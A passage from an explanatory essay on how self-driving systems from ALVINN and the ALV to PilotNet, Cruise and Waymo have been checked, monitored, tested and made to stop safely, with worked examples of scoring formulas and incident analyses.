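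Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game with a track the kart could fall off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

DAgger trains on situations the system has reached, whereas Pomerleau had to guess which situations would matter. But it requires letting a half-trained system drive, which is dangerous on a road, though not in a game. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a safer variant in which the expert steps in when the system is likely to act badly.

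Even DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert being able to recover quickly from the system's mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid the T² growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert. Keeping to a lane is usually easier than the worst case, since a driver who is half a metre off centre can steer back within seconds. But if the van is about to go into a ditch, even the expert may not be able to recover, which would leave the system no correction to learn.

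### What the network relied on

To study what his networks had learned, Pomerleau drew each hidden unit's weights as a picture, with one square for each pixel of the input image. Light squares marked pixels that raised the unit's value when they were bright, and dark squares marked pixels that lowered it.

The hidden units learned to detect different features depending on the training roads. With roads of a fixed width, a typical unit responded to a whole road in one to three particular positions. One such unit responded to a road on the left of the image and raised the outputs for a sharp left turn. With roads of varying width, a typical unit responded to only one edge. On a two-lane highway, the units developed diagonal bands that matched the yellow centre line and the white line on the right, although nobody had programmed the network to look for painted lines.

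The same flexibility caused a failure on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network learned to drive the road well in one direction, but the van swerved from side to side when it went the other way. The weights showed that the network had only weak detectors for the road itself and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left.

Back-propagation strengthens any feature that helps predict the correct steering in the training images, whether or not it is reliable elsewhere. As long as the van travelled in one direction, the ditch reliably showed where the road was. More laps in that direction would only have made the network rely on the ditch more.

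A network can rely on something that exists only in its training images. When Pomerleau's program shifted an image sideways, it had to fill in a strip of ground that the camera had not recorded. At first it copied the nearest known pixels, which smeared features such as painted lines across the strip. The length of the smear closely tracked the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real roads had no smear, and the network drove badly on them. Pomerleau then extended the features along the direction of travel, which cut the average steering error on 100 real images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

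### Validating a network instead of a formula

Engineers could use Red minus Blue's formula and a few measured colours to predict many of its mistakes, such as labelling a shaded ditch as road. They could also check the labelled image, the traced edges and the scene model separately to find which stage had gone wrong.

ALVINN had no such intermediate results to check. The pictures of its weights were informative, and Pomerleau argued that neural networks "are not just black boxes". But in the case of the ditch, he used the pictures to explain a failure that had already occurred. To predict it, someone would have had to notice the ditch detector and then ask what would happen on a road where the ditch was elsewhere.

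Tests of a learned driver therefore need to vary conditions that stayed the same during training, such as the direction of travel, the time of day and the objects beside the road. Hand-built programs need such tests too. The Navlab's colour program revised its colour classes after every image, so nobody could tell from the code alone what it would classify as road an hour later. Its engineers did at least know that it used colour and the shape of the road.

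Retraining a network makes its earlier test results less useful. When Martin Marietta's engineers changed how they set the colour threshold, they did not have to change the geometry program, so tests of that program still applied. Retraining ALVINN, however, could change every weight. After five more minutes of training, the network might handle a bend it had previously missed but do worse on a straight road it had handled before. The old results would still be evidence that the training method could work, but engineers would need to repeat the tests on the new network.

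### PilotNet

NVIDIA began applying the approach to ordinary cars in 2015. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states that the company's system, PilotNet, drew on ideas from ALVINN. PilotNet also drew on DAVE, a 2003 DARPA project in which a network steered a 50-centimetre radio-controlled car around obstacles. DAVE tended to drive towards the sun when the sun was low.

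PilotNet's training cars had left, centre and right cameras, so the side cameras recorded real views from shifted positions. Software created the views in between. In an early test on a small robot, the team used shifted images but no rotated ones, and the robot drifted off a path after a few tens of metres. Adding rotated images, as Pomerleau had done, solved the problem.

The first PilotNet produced a steering angle. Later versions produced a path of 100 points one metre apart, which a separate program followed. Engineers could combine a path with maps or obstacle detection more easily than a steering angle. By 2020 the team was training the network for about two weeks on millions of images.

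Bojarski and colleagues measured performance by the average distance between necessary human takeovers. It rose from about 10 km in early versions of PilotNet to about 500 km on highways in 2020, with one camera and no maps, radar or lidar. The highway figure excludes places where highways split or merge. On one trip of about 1,300 km from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, PilotNet needed a single takeover on the highway. At an average of one takeover every 500 km, a person who drove 20,000 km of highway a year would still have to step in about 40 times.

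A problem similar to the ditch arose when the team trained a car in rainy weather on the course for a demonstration in Las Vegas. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it left its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. Retraining with new images fixed both problems for that event.

An even closer repeat of Pomerleau's smear appeared in 2019. The team tested its networks in a simulator that shifted recorded video to show the view from wherever the simulated car had moved. Simulator scores kept rising while the cars became less steady on real roads. The shifting software assumed flat ground, so it distorted lamp posts and anything else above the road. Because the team had used the same software to make training images, the networks had learned to steer by the distortions.

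To measure this, the engineers recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge. A network that steered by the road would move to the centre of the lane in both simulations, while one that steered by the distortions would tend to copy the driver's position. On a scale where 100% meant copying the driver completely, networks often scored over 50%. The team then trained networks to follow lane centres marked by hand instead of the path the human had driven. Because drivers wander within their lanes, the distortions no longer matched the correct answer, and scores fell below 5%.

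The simulator failed as a test because it had the same flaw as the training data. Better scores could come from better driving or from greater reliance on the flaw, and only a road test or an independent measurement could distinguish the two.

### The case for end-to-end driving

Bojarski and colleagues argue that dividing a driving system into hand-designed stages loses information at each boundary. If perception passes on only a list of lane lines, planning cannot use anything else in the image. They also doubt that anyone could write adequate rules for a snow-covered road or a bridge with a heavily patched surface, both of which resemble failures from the 1980s. PilotNet drove in snow. Maps of the pixels that most affected its output showed that it used the edge between grass and pavement on an unmarked road, and the lower parts of parked cars on a residential street.

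Lower cost is another argument for learning from human drivers. According to Singh (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning*, developers can get training data from any car that records its driver's actions, with little need for people to label images. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end systems are replacing designs with separate stages as the industry's main strategy. It forecasts that widespread sales of these systems, for use under human supervision, will begin in 2026 and 2027.

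### The difficulty of proving it safe

Singh's main objection is that when an end-to-end system behaves badly, engineers struggle to find a specific fault to correct, and may be able to do little except add more data. PilotNet's developers partly agree. They think high performance in a task like driving requires giving up detailed explanations. They also found that labelling mistakes are easy to miss, because a network trained on wrongly labelled images often still drives fairly well.

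Open-loop testing, a common method, misses the problem that Pomerleau identified. It compares the system's planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording, so the system's errors never affect the next image and cannot compound. Closed-loop testing can reveal compounding errors because the system's steering changes what the camera shows next.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that most published work offers better benchmark scores, and that formal guarantees are much less developed. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) attempts such a guarantee. Ghalan and colleagues trained small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph on a highway and an urban road. On each road, they trained one network in clear weather only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

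They then blended each clear image with a foggy one from the same position, using a number from 0 to 1 to set the strength of the fog. They used a method called bound propagation to pass the whole range of blends through the network at once and calculate limits that the steering could not exceed. They compared the average change in steering along the route with the steady steering error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

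On the highway, the calculation agreed with the driving tests in all six cases where it could give an informative answer. The researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds using results from that highway, which weakens this evidence. On the urban road, with the same setting, it agreed in four cases out of six. In the other two, it failed to verify a network that had driven safely, because it allowed for fog or darkness that changed from one position to the next, which the simulator never produced.

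The most interesting results concern the urban network trained only in clear weather:

| Condition | Calculated error at full strength | Worst calculated error at a single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69% of the limit | 101%, at 41% strength |
| Low sun | 37% of the limit | 187%, at 60% strength |

Both cases would have passed a calculation at full strength alone, although the network left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues take this as a sign that the danger lay between the tested conditions. But the laps were driven at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the worse results at intermediate strengths do not explain why the car left its lane. The calculation may have missed the problem because it used images from fixed positions along the route, which left out the views the network received once it began to drift. The researchers have not yet driven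 the car at the intermediate strengths.

They also trained 16 more networks for the urban road in all four conditions, varying their size and random starting weights. None passed the driving test, which was stricter than the original network's. Retraining with the same method therefore may not produce an equally good driver.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* suggests keeping the learned driver but adding a separate program to monitor or limit its decisions. Nobody would need to understand every weight, and engineers could test the monitor separately and keep it unchanged when they retrained the network. The monitor would still need its own reliable way to detect the network's errors.

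## Checking for errors and stopping when unsure

A program that monitors a driving system has to detect mistakes without a correct answer to compare against. The ALV's engineers faced this problem in 1985, because a bad scene model could steer the vehicle off the track. Their software scored every scene model before using it. If the score was too low, the vehicle could follow a stored map or, if it ran out of path, stop gently.

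### The ALV's checks

The first check used the width of the road. The test track was about 6 metres wide, so a road that looked much narrower or wider was probably a mistake. For each point on the road's centre line, Lowrie and colleagues give this formula:

width score = 100 × (1 − (known width − measured width) ÷ known width)

If the program measures the 6-metre road at 5.1 metres, the score is 85.

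The second check was for folds, in which a pothole made the road seem to double back over the vehicle. The program tested whether each centre point was farther ahead than the one before. If one was not, it deleted the scene model and took a new image. The flat-earth model the team later adopted made folds almost impossible, because it treats points higher in the image as farther away. A pothole could still distort the road's edge, but the program could no longer detect the error by checking for a fold.

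The third check compared the new scene model with the reference trajectory, the path the vehicle was already following. The program measured how far the first few new points lay to the side of the old path and calculated a penalty for each:

penalty = offset in metres × width score ÷ 140

The penalty could not exceed 1. Multiplying by the width score gave less influence to points that the program already had reason to doubt. The program then combined the results:

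total = average width score × (1 − average penalty)

Suppose the road is 5.1 metres wide and its centre is 0.35 metres from the old path. The penalty is 0.35 × 85 ÷ 140, or 0.21, and the total score is 85 × 0.79, or about 67. The program discarded scene models that scored below 50, so it would accept this one.

A road of exactly the right width would pass with an offset of up to 0.7 metres, a loose limit for a vehicle that was supposed to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line. Lowrie and colleagues considered the threshold acceptable because it discarded only the most questionable models. That suggests the program rarely rejected a good model. They do not report how often it accepted a bad one, which matters more for safety.

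### Roads that looked too wide

The width formula as printed is flawed because it subtracts the measured width from the known width without taking the absolute value, so a road that looks too wide scores more than 100. The table compares the printed formula with a corrected one, assuming an offset of 0.35 metres.

| Measured width | Width score as printed | Total | Width score with absolute value | Total |
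|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 75 | 61 | 75 | 61 |
| 6 m | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| 7.5 m | 125 | 86 | 75 | 61 |
| 10 m | 167 | 97 | 33 | 31 |

The printed formula gives a road measured as 10 metres wide a better total than one measured correctly. This would have been a serious fault in the ALV, because shaded ground beside the track tended to make the road look too wide.

The error may be only in the paper. Lowrie and colleagues describe the width score as a number from 0 to 100, so the program probably either used the absolute value or capped the score at 100. With only a cap, every road that looked too wide would still have received a perfect score.

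### Errors that passed the checks

Even the corrected formula measures only whether a scene model matches the engineers' assumptions and the previous path, so it can catch a sudden error but miss a gradual one.

Suppose the program mistakes a strip of shaded ground, 1.5 metres wide, for part of the road. It then measures the road as 7.5 metres wide, and its estimate of the centre shifts by 0.75 metres. If the whole strip appears in one image, the total is 45 and the program discards the model. If the strip instead widens by 0.3 metres per image, the estimated centre shifts by only 0.15 metres each time. The totals fall from 85 to 69 over five images, and the program accepts all five. The path is then 0.75 metres off centre, which is beyond the team's limit.

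If the shadow ends and the program finds the true road, the third check now causes it to discard the correct model. That model has a perfect width score, but its total is 46 because it lies 0.75 metres from the old, incorrect path.

### The map and the planned stop

For the demonstration in May 1985, the team surveyed the whole track to within 15 centimetres and stored its centre line as a list of points about a metre apart. When the vision system could not find the road, the software took 15 points from this map and arranged them like a scene model so that the steering programs could use them as usual. The rules allowed this for up to 25% of the distance.

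The map could not have guided the vehicle on its own for the full kilometre, because the navigation unit's position error grew by about 2 metres per kilometre and the vehicle had only 1.5 metres to spare on each side. The software therefore used good scene models to correct the vehicle's position on the map, so the map was not an independent check on vision. In the shadow example, the software would have treated the 0.75-metre disagreement as navigation error and moved the vehicle's estimated position to match the mistaken road.

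If the vehicle reached the end of its path before it had a new one, it stopped gently and waited. A 10-metre path, the longest the 1985 error budget allowed, lasted about 7 seconds at 5 km/h, enough time to process three images. The vehicle could therefore lose one scene model and get the next just in time to avoid stopping.

Thorpe and Kanade describe a simpler rule for the Navlab, in which every planned path ended with the van slowing to a stop. Normally a new path replaced the old one before the van reached that point. If the vision or planning program failed, no new path arrived, so the van stopped before entering unchecked ground, even if no other program detected the failure.

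A planned stop is better than a system that simply switches off, as long as the steering and brakes still work. A California State Assembly paper describes a test car from Pony.ai, a self-driving company, whose driving system shut down after a series of errors. The car quickly hit barriers in the road.

A planned stop protects the vehicle when it has no path to follow, but not when the path is wrong. At a fork, the Navlab's vision program reported whichever branch looked bigger as the road. The van would have followed that branch without stopping, even if the van's route took the other one.

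Many self-driving cars still use maps made in advance, which help where snow or traffic hides the lane markings. But a map can be wrong as soon as a road crew closes a lane. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo suspended highway driving and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones. Around San Francisco and in Phoenix, the cars had passed signs marking ramps as closed and driven into roadworks that were under way.

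On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Until then it had driven on freeways in five of its 13 service areas.

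### How ALVINN estimated its reliability

The ALV's checks tested a scene model, which ALVINN did not produce. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau instead measured how familiar each image was to the network. He added 960 output units, one per pixel of the input image, and trained the network to reproduce the image as well as to steer.

The network could not copy every image accurately, because all the information had to pass through its few hidden units. Those units learned to represent features common in the training images, such as the edges of a one-lane road. If a new image contained something else, such as a fork, the copy was poor.

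Pomerleau compared each image with its copy by calculating their correlation, which is 1 when the two have exactly the same pattern of light and dark:

correlation = (mean of the products − product of the means) ÷ product of the standard deviations

Each product is a pixel in the image multiplied by the corresponding pixel in the copy. The reconstruction error is 1 minus the correlation.

In an invented example, a network has learned a one-lane road that covers the middle two of four pixels. The image is 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and the network's copy is 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3. The correlation is 1, so the error is zero even though the copy has less contrast. If a wider road makes the last pixel 0.8 and the copy stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the error rises to 0.42.

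Pomerleau tested the method on a quarter-mile (400-metre) drive along a one-lane path that became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error correlated strongly (0.92) with the difference between the network's steering and a person's. But the test was small, and the single change from one lane to two may account for much of the correlation.

The Navlab used the estimate in three ways. It drove faster when the error was low. It ran networks for different kinds of road at the same time and steered with whichever had the lowest error, which let it drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). When the map showed a junction ahead, a sudden rise in the error helped confirm that the van had reached it.

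The estimate could also show that none of the networks suited the road, because it measured each one separately instead of only ranking them. It might have caught ALVINN's failure on the dirt road with a ditch, since a ditch on the left would have looked unfamiliar. The estimate's main weakness is that familiarity does not guarantee correct steering, so it could not have caught a mistake on a road that looked just like the training images but needed different steering.

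### Runtime monitors

Engineers now use the term "runtime monitor" for a program that checks a system while it is operating. Some monitors test whether the system's output is plausible, as the ALV's software did. Others check for unfamiliar inputs, which is called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection.

Many of these methods use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, much as ALVINN's extra outputs were. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) explains that simply comparing images can fail because completely different traffic situations often look similar. A red light and a green light may differ by only a few pixels. The paper therefore proposes judging the autoencoder's copy by how much its errors change the system's output. The method had not yet been tested in real driving.

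*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) proposes another method for detecting images unlike the training data. It uses saliency, a measure of how much each part of an image affects the network's output. This should help keep a monitor from flagging unfamiliar scenery that has no effect on the steering. The method would be less useful if something important had no effect on the driving network's output.

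Every monitor also needs a threshold, like the ALV's 50. If it is too lenient, the monitor misses dangerous errors, and if it is too strict, the car keeps stopping for no reason. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms across a fleet. If a monitor checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 images, one car would have a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 360 an hour.

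Detecting a problem is also of little use if the car responds badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but drove on. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo recalled its software because its cars might not stop for standing water on faster roads.

### The minimal risk condition

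When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it should come to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The car might stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or leave the road at the next exit. Some risk remains because a stopped car can still be a hazard.

Stopping was almost always safe for the Navlab because the van drove slowly along a park path with researchers on board to restart it. A driverless taxi may stop in front of a bus or an ambulance with nobody inside who can move it. Two incidents in San Francisco show that the right response depends on the situation.

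### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

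Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. The company told NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car had tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The taxi responded wrongly because its software had misidentified what happened. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally stay put and find out where the person was. Cruise's updated software keeps the car stationary after a crash like this one.

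The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, partly because officials had not seen the dragging in the video at their first meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and had not told officials about the dragging.

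InsideEVs reports that General Motors lost $723 million on Cruise in the quarter before the suspension. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a request to Waymo's remote assistance service for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The car waited at the junction for an answer, which usually came quickly.

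Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates self-driving passenger services. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars send 30, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. A small remote team can support a large fleet only if few cars need help at once, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at the same time.

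Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo said the total included stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), instead describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This is probably the number of stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentages.

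Waymo had some grounds for defending its software. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the company's statement that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But that total doesn't rule out a serious failure at a single junction, such as a car blocking an ambulance.

The city's evidence is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. It describes three cases in which Waymo cars obstructed the fire department:

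- At the substation fire, firefighters had to move a car that was blocking the road.
- A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- A car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told companies to avoid the area.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. The SFMTA acknowledged that its records could not fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. It also thought the records missed many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

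The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo blamed the December delays on the number of requests. More staff could have shortened those delays but would not help a car that had lost its connection.

### Changes since the power cut

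Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information so they send fewer requests for help. Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025) adds that the company promised more training and contact with first responders, and software that would cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively".

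These changes should reduce the backlog, but they also remove some human checks. If a car has misunderstood a junction, waiting for confirmation might prevent a crash. Waymo therefore needs evidence both that its cars stall less often and that they judge dark junctions well enough without help.

Waymo told the commission that the incident raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that companies would test in exercises with local agencies, and for access to data on where and how long cars had stopped. It wanted the requirements to increase with fleet size.

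Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. In a letter to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that he asked for overrides that work and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with officials.

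That month NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and to make changes by the end of July (KFBK News Radio, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). Texas had already moved to require emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). A California law lets police cite the manufacturer of a driverless car for traffic violations and requires companies to follow emergency geofencing rules, which keep cars out of a marked area (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026).

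Another California law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028. The 40-minute ambulance delay in December 2025 would probably have exceeded the 30-minute limit. But half an hour is a long time in an emergency, and the first fire crew reached the burning building that night within four minutes of the call.

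## Testing with recordings, simulation and a test track

Monitors and planned stops deal with errors that occur on the road. The Navlab's engineers also tried to find errors before driving, using a routine similar to the one self-driving car developers use today.

### The Navlab's test routine

Thorpe and Kanade describe the steps in order:

1. The team ran a video recorder on nearly every outing. Its recordings covered sun, cloud and rain, autumn leaves, early morning, noon, dusk and even a partial solar eclipse.
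2. The researchers picked the toughest images, ran their best programs on them and printed the results.
3. They changed the programs or their settings, reran the same images and compared the new results with the old.
4. Once the image processing worked well enough, they simulated the whole system in the laboratory.
5. They repeated the simulations on the van's own computers and checked that all the necessary software was on board.
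6. Only then did they drive.

The third step is now called regression testing. It is meant to catch changes that fix one problem but cause another, such as a new setting that helps with shadows but fails on wet asphalt. The team had found that methods that worked well on one set of images did not always work on others.

The simulation could expose faults that no single image would reveal. The Navlab's programs ran as a pipeline, processing the path in stretches about 4 metres long. While the van drove one stretch, the planner worked on the next, and the vision and laser programs examined the one after that. Vision took about 10 seconds per image and the laser program about 6. The planner needed less than a second on a clear path, but 10 to 20 seconds or more among obstacles. Each program had to wait for the previous one's results, so a delay at any point could stop the van.

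Thorpe and Kanade report that some things still went wrong outdoors, but far fewer than would have without the earlier tests. They do not list the faults they found at each stage.

The simulation could not show whether small steering errors would grow, because its vision program processed stored images that did not change when the simulated van steered. Open-loop tests of learned drivers have the same limitation.

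### Faults that successful runs did not reveal

The Navlab completed dozens of runs without hitting anything, yet its engineers knew that its path planner could steer it into an obstacle. The planner assumed that the van could move in any direction, including sideways. A later step smoothed the path into curves that the van could drive, but the smoothed path "is not guaranteed to miss obstacles". Presumably, none of the runs had included an obstacle that the smoothed path would have hit.

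The Terregator, the team's smaller robot, had a similar problem at sharp turns. It took one image and planned one path for a whole 135-degree turn, and its fixed camera could not see the next stretch of pavement until the robot had finished turning. The robot completed the course, but its engineers called the method "potentially unstable". They found both problems by examining how the system worked, and a record of passes and failures would have contained neither.

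### Deadlines at Martin Marietta

Martin Marietta's engineers used simulation and vehicle tests to work out the ALV's steering and speed controls, but most of their work centred on one test site near Denver. They surveyed the track and could check the vehicle's position against the survey. In early 1986, a University of Maryland researcher helped them write software to record images together with the vehicle's position, so that other groups could test their programs on the data.

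Engineers who test at a single site can tune a program to it without meaning to. Deadlines made this more likely. DARPA moved the first demonstration up by six months, to May 1985, only nine months after Martin Marietta won the contract. The Good Science Project describes a team that relied largely on off-the-shelf parts and struggled with programs that behaved differently from day to day as the light changed. Each change to the software seemed to cause a new problem. The team could start preparing for a demonstration six months ahead, often soon after the previous one, and DARPA added more events for the press.

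In one two-month period before a demonstration, the team ran 400 tests, six or seven a day. But repeated runs at one site are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform elsewhere. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the roads used for a demonstration but failed in a parking lot. The Good Science Project does not explain why.

According to its account, the ALV had also covered 100,000 miles (160,000 km) by April 1986, which is hard to believe. Driving that far would have taken 335 days around the clock even at 20 km/h, a speed the vehicle did not demonstrate until that October.

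In 1985, Lowrie and colleagues at Martin Marietta wrote that the first two demonstrations required no major breakthroughs, but those planned for 1986 and 1987 did. The programme could therefore meet its early milestones with the hardest work still undone. The engineers warned that it would become "shortsighted" unless research concentrated on the long-term problems.

### The case for demonstrations

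The demonstrations forced the engineers to solve problems that laboratory researchers could avoid. A researcher can publish a program that works on a few chosen pictures, but the ALV's vision system had to work on hundreds of pictures in a row to drive a kilometre. If a program handles each image correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 images without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. The speed target also led the team to use special-purpose computers.

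Demonstrations also gave separate research groups a reason to make their software work together. From mid-1986 Carnegie Mellon helped Martin Marietta install the university's software on the ALV, and the groups developed tools that let it run there unchanged. The defence analyst Richard Van Atta, quoted by the Good Science Project, called the ALV "one of the first real tests" of image-understanding techniques in practice. Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's manager for vision research, thought a real vehicle would expose weaknesses in the researchers' methods even if the technology proved out of reach.

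The Navlab team also had a deadline. The van first drove with vision running on board in October 1986, and the team demonstrated it to DARPA in November. But the team had no speed target, so it could drive the van slowly and spend its time on difficult images. The comparison suggests that the ALV's problem was too many fixed targets set too close together, rather than demonstrations themselves.

### What a failure can teach

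Turk and colleagues wrote that analysing a failed test is "often much more informative than a success". Failures in their own work exposed two weaknesses that a successful run would not have revealed. Sampling points fell on dirt at bends, so they learned to move the points with the road, and shadows distorted the threshold, so they found a better way to calculate it.

In information theory, the mathematics of communication, a less likely result carries more information. If engineers are 95% sure that a run will succeed, a success gives them 0.07 bits of information and a failure gives them 4.3 bits, about 58 times as much. If they instead expect the run to fail, a success is more informative.

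A failure is useful only if the team notices it and has enough data to find the cause. Other people can't judge the system unless the team also publishes its failures. Turk and colleagues list the conditions that caused trouble, but not how many runs failed in each.

### Demonstration, development and validation

A test can answer different questions depending on who chooses the conditions and what happens after a failure.

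| Kind of test | Question | Who chooses the conditions | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Can the vehicle do this task? | The team and its sponsor, usually to suit the vehicle | The team fixes the problem or tries again |
| Development test | What goes wrong, and did the latest change help? | The engineers, to provoke faults | They change the system and repeat the test |
| Validation test | Is the vehicle safe enough for its intended use? | Testers, to represent the conditions of use | The failure counts against the system, and a changed system needs new evidence |

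The ALV's public demonstrations showed that the vehicle could follow a particular road on a particular day, but the organisers had not chosen that road to represent all the places where the Army might use the vehicle.

The Navlab's difficult images were good tests during development. But once the team had adjusted its programs to suit them, good results on those images could no longer show how the programs would handle new images. To find that out, the researchers would have needed to set some recordings aside until the programs were finished.

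### Scenario-based testing today

Developers of automated cars now test their systems on large collections of scenarios, which are short traffic situations with a defined starting point and set behaviour for other road users. Some scenarios come from crash records. A 2007 report for NHTSA sorted crashes into 37 types by what happened just before them. Other scenarios come from recorded drives, from engineers' analysis of possible hazards, or from programs that search for situations in which the car fails.

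*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a slower car cuts in". A logical scenario adds a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 10 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario gives every quantity an exact value, so a computer can run it.

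The exact values matter a great deal. Suppose the automated car takes half a second to respond, and the car that cuts in then holds a steady speed:

| Gap | Speed difference | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s² |

The first case needs gentle braking, while the last needs harder braking than most cars can manage even on a dry road. A developer's report that a system "passed the cut-in test" therefore tells readers little unless it includes the values used.

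### Replaying a drive with changes

Developers can also run new software on a recorded drive, much as the Navlab team reran its videos. A modern simulator can change the recording too, for example by making a pedestrian step out a second earlier.

Simulation can be used to find out what would have happened if a safety operator had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) reports 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and other road users or objects. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have done without the operator.

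Recorded road users do not respond to changes in how the simulated car drives. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a recorded car behind may drive straight into the simulated one, although a real driver would have slowed down. Developers therefore replace some recorded vehicles with models of drivers who respond. The test result then depends on whether those models behave like real drivers.

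Simulators also differ in which parts of the system they test. Some give the planning program a perfect list of nearby objects. This is fast, but it skips perception, so it could not have revealed the ALV's trouble with dirt and shadows. Others generate camera and lidar data, which tests more of the system but requires those data to be realistic.

### Measuring coverage

No developer can test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with five possible values each, such as five kinds of weather and five road types, give almost 9.8 million combinations.

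A common shortcut is to test every pair of values at least once, for example every kind of weather with every road type. Each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 1,125. These tests find failures that depend on one or two conditions but can miss those that depend on three, such as low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothes.

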